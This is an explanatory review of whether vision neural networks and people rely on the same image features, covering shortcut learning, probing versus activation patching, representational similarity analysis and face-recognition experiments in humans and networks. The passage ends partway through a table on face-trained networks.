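# Do vision models and humans rely on the same features, and why it matters for alignment

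## What it means for a person and a model to use the same features

Computer vision is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with images. Most computer vision systems today are neural networks, programs with millions or billions of numbers that a training procedure adjusts using example images. The best of them name objects as accurately as people do. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) tested hundreds of networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into object categories. In that test, 111 networks scored within the human range and four scored above it, but the most accurate networks had also come to rely on parts of the image less like those people rely on.

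A feature is a property of an image, such as eyebrow thickness or fur texture, that a person or a network can use to decide what the image shows. In a picture of a cow, the grass, horns and hide are all features. A network can match a person's accuracy without using the same features. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes networks that recognise cows in pastures but miss them on a beach, because grass was a good enough clue during training.

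Whether people and networks rely on the same features matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend and value. People who oversee a system predict its behavior by assuming that it uses the same features they do. Where that assumption fails, they cannot tell beforehand which cases the system will get wrong.

The word "alignment" has a second meaning in this field. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, define representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) narrows this to agreement between a model's and people's representations of the same images. Behavioural alignment is the extent to which their answers match, including their errors. Both differ from AI alignment,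 because a face recogniser could match human perception perfectly and still serve a purpose that most people would reject. But Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that matching representations could be a step towards matching values.

### From pixels to an answer

A network receives a digital photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the strength of red, green and blue. A photograph 224 pixels square, a common size, becomes about 150,000 numbers. The network transforms them in stages called layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit multiplies numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes on the total, often after replacing a negative total with zero. In a network that classifies images, the last layer holds one score for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score.

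Vision models commonly use one of two designs. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so a filter for vertical edges, for example, works anywhere. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and combines information across the lists at every layer. Many vision transformers also have an extra list, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch and which the network uses to compute its answer. An image's representation in a layer of either kind of network, or in a region of the brain, is the pattern of activity the image produces there.

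Training usually starts from random weights. The procedure repeatedly feeds in images, measures the error between the model's output and a target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Nobody specifies which features to use, so the model can learn any that reduce the error. The choice of target therefore matters a great deal.

The training target for an object-trained network is a category, such as teapot or beagle. The target for a face-trained network is a person's identity, so the network must preserve differences between faces that a network sorting people from dogs could discard. A vision-language model learns from images together with text. CLIP, a well-known early example, learned to give an image and its caption similar representations, and mismatched images and captions dissimilar ones. Self-supervised training uses no labels and takes its target from the images themselves,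 for instance by requiring two crops of the same photograph to produce similar representations.

Researchers can use artificial images to test how far the task determines a network's features. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, drew objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours and trained networks to name one of the three properties. Before training, all three could be recovered from the networks' activity at rates above chance. Training made the target property easier to recover and the other two harder, though they could still be recovered at rates above chance.

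Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on images in which two properties each predicted the correct answer perfectly, so either was enough to succeed. When those properties were shape and colour, colour could still be recovered almost perfectly from one of the networks, but shape became harder to recover from some layers than it had been before training. Across the networks, colour was favoured over shape and shape over texture, which matched how easily each property could be recovered from untrained networks. With simpler, non-visual inputs, an easy but less reliable feature sometimes suppressed a harder and more reliable one. So when several features could solve a task, a network may rely on a different one than a person would.

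### Coarse and fine detail

Features differ in scale, which vision scientists describe by spatial frequency. *Using perceptual tasks to selectively measure magnocellular and parvocellular performance* explains that any image is mathematically equal to a sum of broad and narrow waves of light and dark. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles in a given distance. Researchers count cycles per degree of visual angle when they care about the size of the image at the eye, and cycles per face width when they care about scale relative to the face. Low frequencies carry coarse shape, while high frequencies carry fine edges and texture.

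Blurring a photograph removes its high frequencies, and the opposite filter removes the low ones and leaves something close to a line drawing. *Lost in the Forest, Stuck in the Trees* used both versions of 42 faces, one keeping only frequencies below 2 cycles per degree and the other only those above 6.

Blurring an image can make it easier to recognise. A portrait of Abraham Lincoln reduced to large square blocks is hard to recognise because the blocks' sharp borders add high frequencies that mask the coarse face underneath. Blurring removes those frequencies. *Depth Structure from Asymmetric Shading Supports Face Discrimination* credits the demonstration to Harmon and Julesz. The frequencies people favour also depend on the task. *The Predictive Role of Low Spatial Frequencies in Automatic Face Processing* describes mixed findings, with judgements of emotion and of gender apparently drawing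 on different ranges. The range useful to a network may differ from all of these. Geirhos and colleagues note that networks can exploit high-frequency patterns almost invisible to people.

### Extracting a feature, using it, and finding the same images alike

Suppose a person and a network sort two hundred photographs, half of cows on grass and half of camels on sand. The person goes by the animal and the network by the colour of the ground. Both score 100 per cent. "Do they use the same features?" could now mean any of these:

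- **Can both extract the feature?** Quite possibly. The network's activity may carry information about humps and horns that has no effect on its answer.
- **Does the feature change both systems' decisions?** No. Altering the animal would change the person's answer and leave the network's as it was.
- **Do both find the same images alike?** They may well. Each can treat two cow photographs as similar and a cow and a camel as different, because animal and ground always go together.

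The perfect scores are compatible with all of these answers. A photograph of a cow on sand reveals a difference between the two systems, because the person labels it "cow" and the network labels it "camel". One such photograph is not enough for the comparison of similarities. Swapping all the backgrounds would not help either, because if every cow stood on sand and every camel on grass, the two systems would still group the photographs in the same way. The comparison needs a mix of the old and new photographs.

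Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new images that followed this pattern, but did no better than chance once the positions changed. It had learned to use location, whereas people would typically use shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller than the stars. Randomising the sizes would have exposed that rule, but moving the shapes would not. A test can only reveal reliance on the features it changes, so the experimenter has to think of those features.

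To find out whether a network extracts a feature, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read the feature off the network's activity. If it succeeds, the feature is decodable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that the information may be left over from earlier processing, with nothing later in the network drawing on it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and has three internal units:

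| Unit | Computes | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *i* + *j* | 0 |
| 2 | *i* + *j* + *k* | 1 |
| 3 | *k* | 0 |

A probe on unit 1 recovers *i* + *j* without error, but setting that unit to any other value would not change the output.

Showing that a network uses a feature requires intervening on the network's activity. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with a technique called activation patching on a 12-layer vision transformer that counted black shapes on a grid. They recorded its activity on an image with two shapes, transplanted part of that activity into a run on an image with one shape, and checked whether the answer changed from one to two.

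In the middle layers, transplanting the activity belonging to a shape that both images contained was enough to change the answer to two, although probes could read the count from such patches only weakly. In the final layers, probes read the count from the same kind of patch with over 90 per cent accuracy, but transplanting it did not change the answer. The class token showed a similar gap. Probes could read the count from it from the middle layers on, but transplanting it changed the answer only in the last layers. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images. This was one network on a very artificial task, but *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a related split in Chameleon-7B, a much larger model that handles images and text. A probe succeeded at every layer, while the causal effect was concentrated in a few.

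Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the standard test of whether two systems find the same images alike, measures how much a system's activity differs between every pair of images, then correlates the table of differences with the corresponding table for another system. RSA can therefore compare a brain with a network even though they have no parts in common, but the tables do not record what made two images similar. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) imagine one system that responds only to shape and another that responds only to how surfaces reflect light. Both systems would represent light bulbs as similar to glossy balloons and different from dogs, although they respond to different features.

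The experimenters trained one network to sort ordinary photographs into ten categories. They trained a second on copies of the photographs, each with one added pixel whose position indicated the category. Without that pixel, the second network performed near chance. The experimenters had placed the pixels close together for categories that the ordinary network represented as similar. On images containing the pixels, the two networks' similarity tables matched almost as well as those of two ordinary networks. The match was much weaker when the pixel positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's similarities. In another experiment, networks that depended on a small added patch matched recordings from monkey visual cortex as well as normally trained networks did.

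The coincidence was deliberate, so the experiments show that similar geometry can arise without shared features, but not how often it does. Dujmović and colleagues argue that natural image sets are prone to this coincidence because cats and dogs, for example, resemble each other in shape, colour and texture.

RSA can also miss a feature that a system uses. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, discuss a small network that learned an easy feature and a hard one, both without error. The easy feature explained over half of the variation in the layer just before the answer, and the hard one about 5 per cent. Under RSA, networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy one and very different from networks that had learned only the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues favour a stricter definition of "representation", in which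 activity represents something only if the information can be reliably decoded from it and changing the activity changes behaviour in the expected way.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

Similar accuracy is the weakest evidence that a person and a model use the same features. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare it to quicksort and bubblesort, two programs that sort a list into the same order by different steps. Disagreement is more informative, which is one reason to study errors. When two systems answer differently, they must differ in their representations or in how they turn representations into answers. Geirhos and Meding (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, treat consistent errors on the same images as a necessary condition for similar strategies, so a mismatch is stronger evidence against shared features than a match is for them. Because clear photographs produce too few errors to compare,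 Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compare people and models on images distorted to different degrees.

Evidence about the features people use comes mostly from changing the image, because researchers cannot transplant activity from one run of a human brain to another as they can in a network. An experimenter thickens a face's eyebrows, filters out a range of spatial frequencies or gives a cat an elephant's skin texture, then checks whether the person's answer changes. Researchers can give a network the same images, so this is the most direct way to compare the features that people and networks use. Attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a model's decision, also provide evidence about use, but they only give a location. A highlighted flank could matter for its outline or for its fur. Probes show which features can be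 decoded, but they must be combined with an intervention to show whether those features are used. For comparisons of geometry, the human data are people's judgements of which images look alike and recordings of their brain activity.

### The noise ceiling

People disagree with one another, and with themselves from one day to the next, which limits how closely any model can match them. If seven out of ten people label a face "surprised" and three label it "afraid", a model that gives one label can agree with at most seven of them. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given this disagreement. *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* estimates one from this kind of inconsistency in labels. A score means little without the ceiling, because a correlation of 0.30 is poor if the ceiling is 0.80 but nearly perfect if it is 0.32.

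For RSA, *Statistical inference on representational geometries* gives an upper and a lower estimate of the noise ceiling. The upper estimate is the score of the table of differences that best fits all participants, a score that by construction no model can beat. The lower estimate comes from fitting the best table to all participants but one and testing it on the person left out. When a model does not fall significantly below the ceiling, the data don't justify rejecting it, and finding its remaining faults would take more data.

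A simpler ceiling is the agreement between individuals. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (2026) judged 35 networks against each participant's median correlation with the other participants. Xu and colleagues used the agreement between people's errors as their ceiling, and no model they tested came near it. In 11 of their 65 distortion conditions, people did not score reliably above chance. Agreement between people was very low under the most severe distortions, so a model's low score there is weak evidence about the model.

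Lampinen and colleagues doubt that disagreement between individuals is all noise. Two brains may perform the same computation with different patterns of activity, and that difference lowers the human ceiling. In their example, networks trained on several easy features resembled networks trained on hard ones more closely than the hard-feature networks resembled each other, even though the easy-feature networks' representations could not solve the hard tasks. Similarly, a model could reach the human ceiling and still lack features that every participant uses.

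## What experiments show about how people recognise faces

Researchers have learned which facial features people use mainly by blurring, inverting, cutting up and editing photographs, then checking whether people can still recognise the face. In a recognition task, participants name a face, usually a celebrity's, from memory. In a matching task, they decide whether two photographs shown side by side are of the same person.

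### How little detail is enough

*Face Recognition by Humans*, a book chapter by Sinha, Balas and colleagues, describes an experiment with colour photographs of 36 celebrities. Participants saw very blurred versions first, then gradually sharper ones. Nobody told them which celebrities to expect, so guessing would almost never have worked. They recognised more than half of the faces when the blur left only as much detail as a picture 7 pixels wide and 10 pixels high. At 19 by 27 pixels, their accuracy was close to its maximum.

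Two other groups saw only the eyes, nose and mouth. One group saw them laid out side by side, and the other saw them in their normal arrangement. Both groups did poorly even when the blur was fairly slight. So at low resolution, people depend heavily on the hair, the jaw and the outline of the head. The chapter also reproduces a photograph of Bill Clinton and Al Gore, doctored so that both men have the same eyes, nose and mouth. At first glance it looks like an ordinary picture.

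These pixel counts limit the spatial frequencies a picture can contain. One light-dark cycle needs at least two pixels, so a picture 7 pixels wide has at most 3.5 cycles per face width, and one 19 pixels wide has at most 9.5. People use finer detail when it is available. *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information* (Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin, 2001) reports that earlier studies put the most useful range for recognising a face somewhere between 8 and 32 cycles per face. The 7-pixel result therefore shows that people can manage with very little detail, but it is little evidence of what they normally rely on.

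Fine detail alone is not enough for people to recognise faces reliably. Sinha and colleagues' 2006 review, *Face Recognition by Humans: Nineteen Results All Computer Vision Researchers Should Know About*, cites an experiment by Graham Davies and others in which people recognised 90 per cent of a set of photographs but only 47 per cent of line drawings that kept just the contours. Yet caricatures and quick pen portraits are often easy to recognise. The review's explanation is that a skilled artist's lines also show which areas of the face are light and which are dark.

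### Negatives and squeezed faces

Experiments with photographic negatives support that answer. People are much worse at recognising faces in negatives, even though a negative swaps light and dark but keeps every edge in place and the same amount of detail at each spatial frequency. This suggests that people don't rely on the positions of edges alone. Recognition also drops for line drawings.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that people recognise faces less well in photographic negatives because negatives disrupt the information in pigmentation, meaning how the skin, hair and eyes reflect light. They consider pigmentation at least as important as shape for recognising faces, and colour most helpful when shape is hard to make out. But a negative also reverses shading, which people use to see depth, so the drop in recognition doesn't by itself prove that pigmentation is responsible.

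Squeezing a photograph distorts the shape of the face but leaves its colouring mostly intact. Celebrity photographs squeezed to a quarter of their width were as easy to recognise as the originals. People evidently don't need the true distance between the eyes, or the true ratio of a face's height to its width. Squeezing preserves ratios along a single direction, such as the distance between the eyes compared with the width of the mouth. Sinha and colleagues think people may use these ratios, though the experiment didn't test this idea.

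### Wholes, parts and spacing

People find a face much harder to recognise when a photograph of it is turned upside down, even though the photograph contains the same information. Duchaine and Yovel (2008), in *Face Recognition*, trace this finding to a 1969 experiment by Robert Yin, whose participants memorised faces, aeroplanes, houses and stick figures and later tried to pick them out. Faces were the easiest of these to recognise when upright and the hardest when upside down.

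Many researchers take this as a sign of holistic processing, in which people perceive a face as a whole, so that judging one part is affected by the others. Three other experiments test the idea more directly:

- **The composite task.** Andrew Young and colleagues joined the top half of one famous face to the bottom half of another and asked people to name one half. People took much longer when the halves lined up than when the experimenters slid them apart. With upside-down faces, the alignment made no difference.
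- **The part-whole task.** James Tanaka and Martha Farah had people learn faces with names, then asked whether, for example, a particular nose belonged to a particular person. People did much better when they saw the nose in the original face than when they saw it alone. The advantage disappeared for upside-down faces, and it never appeared for houses.
- **The half-face task.** Galit Yovel and colleagues measured how well people matched left halves, right halves and complete faces. If the brain handled the halves independently, accuracy on complete faces should be *p*(L) + *p*(R) − *p*(L)*p*(R), where *p*(L) and *p*(R) are the accuracies for each half. With 60 per cent on each half, for instance, the prediction is 84 per cent. People beat the prediction with upright faces, and the extra benefit shrank or vanished with inverted ones.

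Most researchers accept these effects but disagree about which information the special processing of upright faces extracts. One camp holds that it is mainly spacing, such as the distance between the eyes or the height of the mouth. People notice very small shifts in the position of a feature in an upright face, and they find a learned feature harder to recognise when the other features have moved. In experiments by Alejo Freire, Richard Le Grand and their colleagues, turning faces upside down hurt people's ability to spot changes in spacing far more than their ability to spot changed eyes or mouths.

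Duchaine and Yovel object that the comparison was unfair because the two tasks weren't equally difficult and the replacement parts differed in brightness and contrast as well as shape. People can notice a darker mouth whether a face is upright or inverted, without any special skill with faces. When several later studies matched the difficulty and changed only the shape of the parts, inversion hurt both tasks by similar amounts. With upright faces, people who were good at spotting changes in spacing were also good at spotting changes in parts, but skill at one didn't predict skill at the other with inverted faces or houses. This suggests that a shared process handles both kinds of information in upright faces.

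Abudarham and Yovel (2016), in *Reverse engineering the face space*, raise a different problem for the spacing account. Experiments on spacing usually move the eyes within a single face, which people detect easily. But recognising someone requires comparing different faces, and people are bad at judging which of two strangers has wider-set eyes. Together with the results on squeezed celebrity faces, this makes it hard to maintain that people rely mainly on exact spacing. It doesn't count against holistic processing more broadly, because the composite and part-whole effects don't depend on spacing being special.

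Holistic processing does not fully explain how people recognise faces. The composite and part-whole tasks show that people's judgement of one part depends on the rest of the face, but they do not show which properties of the face people combine.

### Erasing parts and revealing patches

To test how much eyebrows and eyes matter for recognition, Javid Sadr and colleagues digitally erased one or the other from photographs of 50 celebrities and asked people to name them. Erasing the eyebrows reduced recognition significantly, and more than erasing the eyes did. Sinha and colleagues, who describe the experiment, suggest that eyebrows may matter because they are large and stand out from the skin, which keeps them visible at a distance, and because they sit on a ridge of bone where shadows affect them less. They add that people may already watch eyebrows closely for signs of emotion.

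Erasing part of a face also makes it look odd, which could itself disturb recognition, and the experimenter has to choose the part beforehand. In *Bubbles*, Gosselin and Schyns (2001) introduced a method that avoids this choice. They showed people random patches of an image and worked out which ones helped people answer correctly.

Bonnar and colleagues used Bubbles on ten faces, each photographed with a neutral and a happy expression. Forty-five students first learned the ten people's names, then split into three groups. One group named the person in each picture, another judged whether it was a man or a woman, and the third judged whether the face had an expression. The procedure went like this:

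1. A program separated each photograph into six ranges of spatial frequency. It left the coarsest range visible throughout, because an earlier study had found nothing in it that identified a face.
2. It covered each of the other five ranges with a grey mask containing soft-edged holes, the "bubbles", at random positions. The holes were smaller for finer detail, so that each one always revealed three light-dark cycles.
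3. It added the visible pieces together into a single patchy face and showed it to the participant.
4. It changed the number of holes to keep each participant at about 75 per cent correct.
5. For every position and frequency range, the experimenters divided the number of correct answers given while that spot was visible by the number of times it had been visible.

Suppose the left eye was visible in 200 trials and the participant answered 170 of them correctly. The eye's score is 0.85, above the overall accuracy of 0.75, so seeing the eye helped. If a patch of cheek scores 0.75, seeing it made no difference.

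People used different information from the same photographs depending on the question. To name a person, they used the eyes and mouth at every scale, and the chin also helped. To tell men from women, they used the finest detail only around one eye. To judge expression, they used the mouth but not the eyes. The most useful frequencies were 11.25 to 22.5 cycles per face for identity and a coarser 5.62 to 11.25 for expression. Participants needed an average of 33 holes to name a person, 20 to judge sex and 15 to judge expression, though part of that gap must come from guessing, which succeeds one time in ten with names and one time in two with the other questions.

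Bonnar and colleagues also ran the procedure on a computer program that matched the visible patches against stored pictures, without representing eyes or mouths. The areas useful to the program overlapped only partly with the areas people used, so people weren't simply relying on the places where the photographs differed most.

Bubbles shows which regions of a face people use, but not which features within those regions. Abudarham, Bate and colleagues (2021), in *Developmental prosopagnosics and super recognizers rely on the same facial features used*, point out that a result such as "the mouth region matters" doesn't show whether people use the thickness of the lips or the width of the mouth. The choice of photographs also limits the results. Bonnar and colleagues gave all ten faces the same hairstyle, so their experiment couldn't have found that hair was useful. Seeing a face through scattered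 holes may also encourage people to inspect separately parts that they would normally take in together.

Murray and Gold (2004) also criticised the mathematics behind Bubbles. Gosselin and Schyns use a formula to relate what an observer has in memory, what the image contains and what the observer uses. Murray and Gold showed that this formula holds for a linear observer, who adds up weighted evidence from the image, but not for observers in general. They dispute the claim that a Bubbles image completely reveals what the observer is looking for. The method is still used, for example by Côté, Lamontagne and colleagues (2026), who applied it to the simpler task of detecting that something is a face. The eye region was the most useful in all three of their experiments.

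### Twenty named features

Abudarham and Yovel wanted properties that they could name, so they started with a list of twenty features, including lip thickness, jaw width, skin texture and the distance between the eyes. Fifty-five people each rated photographs of 100 white men on four of these features. Together, their ratings gave each face twenty numbers. Abudarham and Yovel calculated the distance between two faces by adding up the differences between their numbers.

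The researchers then measured how well people agreed with one another about each feature, reasoning that if observers can't agree on who has the wider mouth, mouth width won't help anyone tell people apart. A separate group of 36 people compared pairs of faces directly, which gave a second measure of agreement. Both scores were the typical correlation between two raters.

For the main experiment, Abudarham and Yovel picked five features with high agreement and five with low agreement. They replaced these features in 15 new faces with ones from other men's photographs, chosen to be as different as possible from the originals. Forty-eight people then rated, on a scale from 1 to 6, whether an edited face and a different photograph of the original man showed the same person. Critical features are those that made a face look like a different person when replaced.

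| Critical features | Agreement: rating / comparing | Non-critical features | Agreement: rating / comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lip thickness | 0.80 / 0.75 | Mouth size | 0.34 / 0.21 |
| Hair colour | 0.77 / 0.71 | Eye distance | 0.37 / 0.27 |
| Eye colour | 0.75 / 0.73 | Face proportion | 0.53 / 0.38 |
| Eye shape | 0.72 / 0.61 | Skin colour | 0.45 / 0.57 |
| Eyebrow thickness | 0.71 / 0.63 | Nose size | 0.49 / 0.60 |

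The experimenters scaled the ratings so that 0 was the rating people gave to two unedited photographs of the same man and 1 was the average rating for two different men. Changing a face's critical features produced a score of 1.03, so people saw it as a different man's face. Changing non-critical features produced a score of 0.47.

Bigger edits can't explain the gap. In another condition, the critical features came from randomly chosen faces and therefore changed less. By the raters' measurements, those faces were closer to the originals (a distance of about 16) than the faces with non-critical changes (about 21), but they still scored 0.92. People could see the non-critical changes but gave them much less weight when deciding who it was.

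The division between critical and non-critical features is not sharp. A score of 0.47 is about halfway to the score for a different person, so the non-critical features still matter. When people compared faces directly, they agreed about nose size (0.60) almost as much as about eye shape (0.61). The experiment also did not deliberately swap ten of the twenty features, including eyebrow shape and jaw width. Some of those ten changed by accident, because copying another man's hair sometimes altered hair length and forehead height.

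Abudarham and Yovel suggest that people rely on these features because they stay the same from one photograph to the next. When raters compared a face seen from the front with one turned to the side, their agreement fell most for jaw width, chin shape, face proportion and the size and shape of the nose. It fell little or not at all for most of the features with high agreement. Skin colour, similarly, varies with the lighting. This also explains an apparent conflict with the evidence from negatives, since pigmentation can matter a great deal through hair and eyes even though overall skin colour is an unreliable guide. Rosemblaum, Guy and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrent emergence of view invariance, sensitivity to critical features, and identity face*, report that networks become sensitive to critical features as they learn to classify identities.

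### Do different observers use different features?

People recognise familiar faces so much better than unfamiliar ones that the two might seem to rely on different features. In *Face perception*, Oruc, Balas and Landy (2019) describe an experiment in which people sorted everyday photographs into one pile per person. The photographs showed only two people, both strangers to the participants, but the typical participant made eight piles. Participants rarely put two different people in the same pile, but they often failed to see that different photographs showed the same person. They made few or no mistakes when the photographs showed celebrities.

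Researchers have tested whether familiarity with a face changes which features people use to recognise it. *Critical features for face recognition* (2019) found that people use the same critical features to recognise familiar faces as to match unfamiliar ones. *The same critical features are used for identification* (2019) found that only the features with high agreement contributed to identity, even after people had seen the same photograph of a person many times and could have learned the other features.

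The pattern also holds for people who are unusually good or bad at recognising faces. Abudarham and colleagues replaced between one and five features in photographs of ten male American celebrities, then tested 33 "super-recognisers", who have exceptional memory for faces, and 36 other people. Hardly anyone in either group could name the celebrities when four or five critical features had been changed. With four or five non-critical features changed, super-recognisers still did well and ordinary participants did somewhat worse. In a separate matching task, people with lifelong difficulty recognising faces also found critical changes more noticeable than non-critical ones. In the team's earlier experiments, replacing the hair had a larger effect than replacing any other single feature. The Bubbles experiment could not have detected this because its faces had standard hairstyles.

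People can use the same features but differ in how well they use them. In a Bubbles experiment that Abudarham and colleagues cite, super-recognisers relied more on the eyebrows, eyes and mouth than other people did, and people with face blindness relied on them less.

Experience shapes how well people recognise faces. People generally find it harder to tell apart and remember faces from racial groups they seldom see, which is called the other-race effect. In the sorting task, they make even more piles per person for such faces. Oruc and colleagues explain that young infants can distinguish faces of many groups but lose this ability for groups they rarely see. In one experiment, researchers raised monkeys without letting them see any faces, then showed them either monkey faces or human faces. The monkeys became good at distinguishing whichever kind they had seen. The number of faces a person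 sees also seems to matter, since adults from sparsely populated areas tend to be worse at recognising faces, even of their own race.

The features people use to recognise faces may differ between groups of faces. Abudarham and Yovel's experiments used only the faces of white men, whose hair colour varies widely. They note that hair colour varies little among Asian or African faces and may not be a critical feature for recognising them.

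Training can change the strategy. In *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists*, Hahn, Phillips and colleagues (2026) tested 27 people who compare faces for United States federal agencies. Each specialist saw photographs of two complete faces and a third, covered face, and had to decide which of the two people the third photograph showed. They could uncover one of nine regions at a time, and lost points for every region after the first. Specialists who could choose the regions made 76 per cent of their decisions after seeing just one, and they chose ears far more often than any other region.

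Decisions based on ears alone were 93 per cent correct, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure for foreheads was 94 per cent, but it is much less certain because specialists seldom chose them. Across all nine regions, how often specialists chose a region was not significantly related to how accurate they were when using it.

Ears seem to help only under some conditions. In *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy*, people told to focus on the eyebrows got better at matching complete faces, while focusing on the eyes made no difference and focusing on the ears made them worse. Many of the specialists had learned at work to study ears, and the points system discouraged them from looking further. When the whole face is visible, attending to the ears may distract people from more useful information.

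### Looking similar and being the same person

Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *AlignFace*, asked people a slightly different question and got a different ranking of features. They took 480 photographs of 120 people and made two edited versions of each, changing three to fifteen attributes each time. They adapted their list of twenty attributes from Abudarham and Yovel's, removing the ears and adding lip colour. Seventy-eight participants chose which edited version looked more like the original. Another 611 made the same choice while considering just one attribute, such as lip colour. The resulting dataset is called FACETS.

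Huang and colleagues then estimated how strongly each attribute influenced the choice between whole faces. Face aspect ratio (whether a face is short and wide or tall and narrow) and forehead height had much more influence than mouth size or lip colour.

The FACETS results partly agree with the earlier list. Mouth size mattered little in both studies. Forehead height wasn't one of Abudarham and Yovel's five critical features, but raters had agreed well on it. The clear conflict is over facial proportions, which Abudarham and Yovel found non-critical but which ranked among the most influential attributes in FACETS.

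The FACETS result could be due to its use of a single photograph for all three pictures, which kept the angle of the head and the position of the camera fixed. Under those conditions, the proportions of a face are a reliable cue, and a stretched face looks clearly different from the original. Proportions are less reliable for deciding whether two separate photographs show the same person, because they appear to change with the angle of the head. People also still recognise celebrities in squeezed photographs, even though the faces look very different from the originals.

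But the two studies differ in other ways. Stretching a face moves everything in it, so it may be a larger change than any edit to the lips. FACETS included women and Asian faces, and its editing software worked differently from Abudarham and Yovel's cutting and pasting. Judgements of similarity and identity also can't be entirely separate. In Abudarham and Yovel's first experiment, pairs of faces that were close together on the twenty features scored 4.2 out of 6 for similarity, and distant pairs only 1.76. People probably use many of the same features for both judgements but weight them differently. Confirming this would require asking people both questions about the same edited faces.

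The observer's own background also mattered. White and Asian participants were more sensitive to aspect ratio and forehead height in faces from their own group, and to skin colour and cheek shape in faces from the other group. Huang and colleagues conclude that no single measure of similarity suits everyone.

Huang and colleagues used the data to train AlignFace, a program that scores how similar two faces will look to people. It first estimates the difference in each of the twenty attributes, then combines the estimates using a separate curve for each attribute, so a user can see which attributes produced the score. It agreed with people's choices 87 per cent of the time, but the researchers had removed the comparisons on which participants were closely divided.

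### Features that nobody thought to name

An experiment that edits a fixed list of features can't reveal features missing from that list. In Abudarham and Yovel's work, the distance between two faces on all twenty features correlated at 0.72 with how different the faces looked to people, so the list accounts for about half of the variation in people's rankings (0.72² ≈ 0.52). The five features with the highest agreement correlated at 0.62, which accounts for about 38 per cent. Some of the remaining variation must be disagreement between observers, which no feature could explain. The rest could come from properties missing from the list or from combinations of listed ones.

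Measuring agreement between raters also favours features that people can describe and rate consistently. Someone might recognise a friend by the exact curve of a cheek without being able to say so, and raters asked about "cheek shape" might disagree. Such a feature would look unimportant by this measure, however much people relied on it.

The Bubbles method doesn't need a list of named features, but it scores each spot in the image separately. People may use relations between parts of a face, such as its symmetry or the contrast between hair and skin. That information is available only when the right patches happen to be visible together, so averaging over single spots would dilute it.

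All these methods also assume that people use much the same features for every face. Oruc and colleagues discuss evidence that each face varies in its own way. For example, one person's appearance may change greatly with a smile and another's with the lighting. They raise the possibility that people learn these variations separately for each person they know. If so, some of what lets someone recognise their sister would apply only to her face, so it could not appear on a general list of features.

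## The same face experiments run on networks

Experimenters can give a network the same photographs they show people, but they need a substitute for a person's answer. They usually compare the network's representations of two photographs. They record the activity of a late layer for each photograph as a list of numbers, then calculate the distance between the two lists. A short distance counts as "same person" and a long one as "different people".

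Using distances to decide whether two photographs show the same person requires a cut-off. If photographs of the same person were never more than 0.5 apart and photographs of different people never less than 0.6, a cut-off of 0.55 would get every pair right. In practice the two ranges overlap, so some pairs fall on the wrong side. In *Face recognition depends on specialized mechanisms tuned to view-invariant facial features*, Abudarham, Grosbard and Yovel tried every possible cut-off on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of paired photographs from the web, and kept the best one. A face-trained network got 96.5 per cent of the pairs right, close to the 97.5 per cent that people achieve. An object-trained network of the same design got 69.8 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

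Most of the human experiments are easy to run on networks. To test inversion, experimenters turn both photographs upside down and measure how far accuracy falls. To test a facial feature, they edit it and measure how far the network's representation of the face moves.

A poor score doesn't prove that a network's activity lacks information about identity. The distance gives every number in the list the same weight, so it may miss information that a newly trained last layer could recover.

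### Upside-down faces and unfamiliar groups

Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, used networks to study why human face recognition has its peculiarities. Networks trained to tell people apart developed several of these peculiarities. Their accuracy dropped disproportionately for upside-down faces, and it dropped for races that were rare in their training data. They also resembled humans in which faces they represented as similar.

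Networks trained on objects showed none of this. Networks trained to sort objects and detect faces didn't either, even though Dobs and colleagues gave them as much experience with faces as the face-trained networks had. Exposure to many faces was evidently not enough, and the network had to learn to tell them apart. In *Computational insights into human perceptual expertise for familiar and unfamiliar face recognition*, Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut also tested untrained networks with random weights. Only training on faces made a network much good at matching photographs of people who weren't in its training data.

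Dobs and colleagues then tested whether the inversion effect is specific to faces, and found that it depends on what the network was trained on. A network trained to tell cars apart did worse on upside-down cars, and networks trained on upside-down faces did worse on upright ones.

*Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization* (Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel, 2026) measured how these effects grow by training 1,224 networks, each on between 2 and 300,000 photographs of white adults. Each network's score was the probability that it placed two photographs of the same person closer together than photographs of two different people. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect matching scores 1. The table gives the average drop in score compared with upright white adult faces.

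| Training photographs | Asian faces | Babies' faces | Upside-down faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–9 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 10–99 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.006 |
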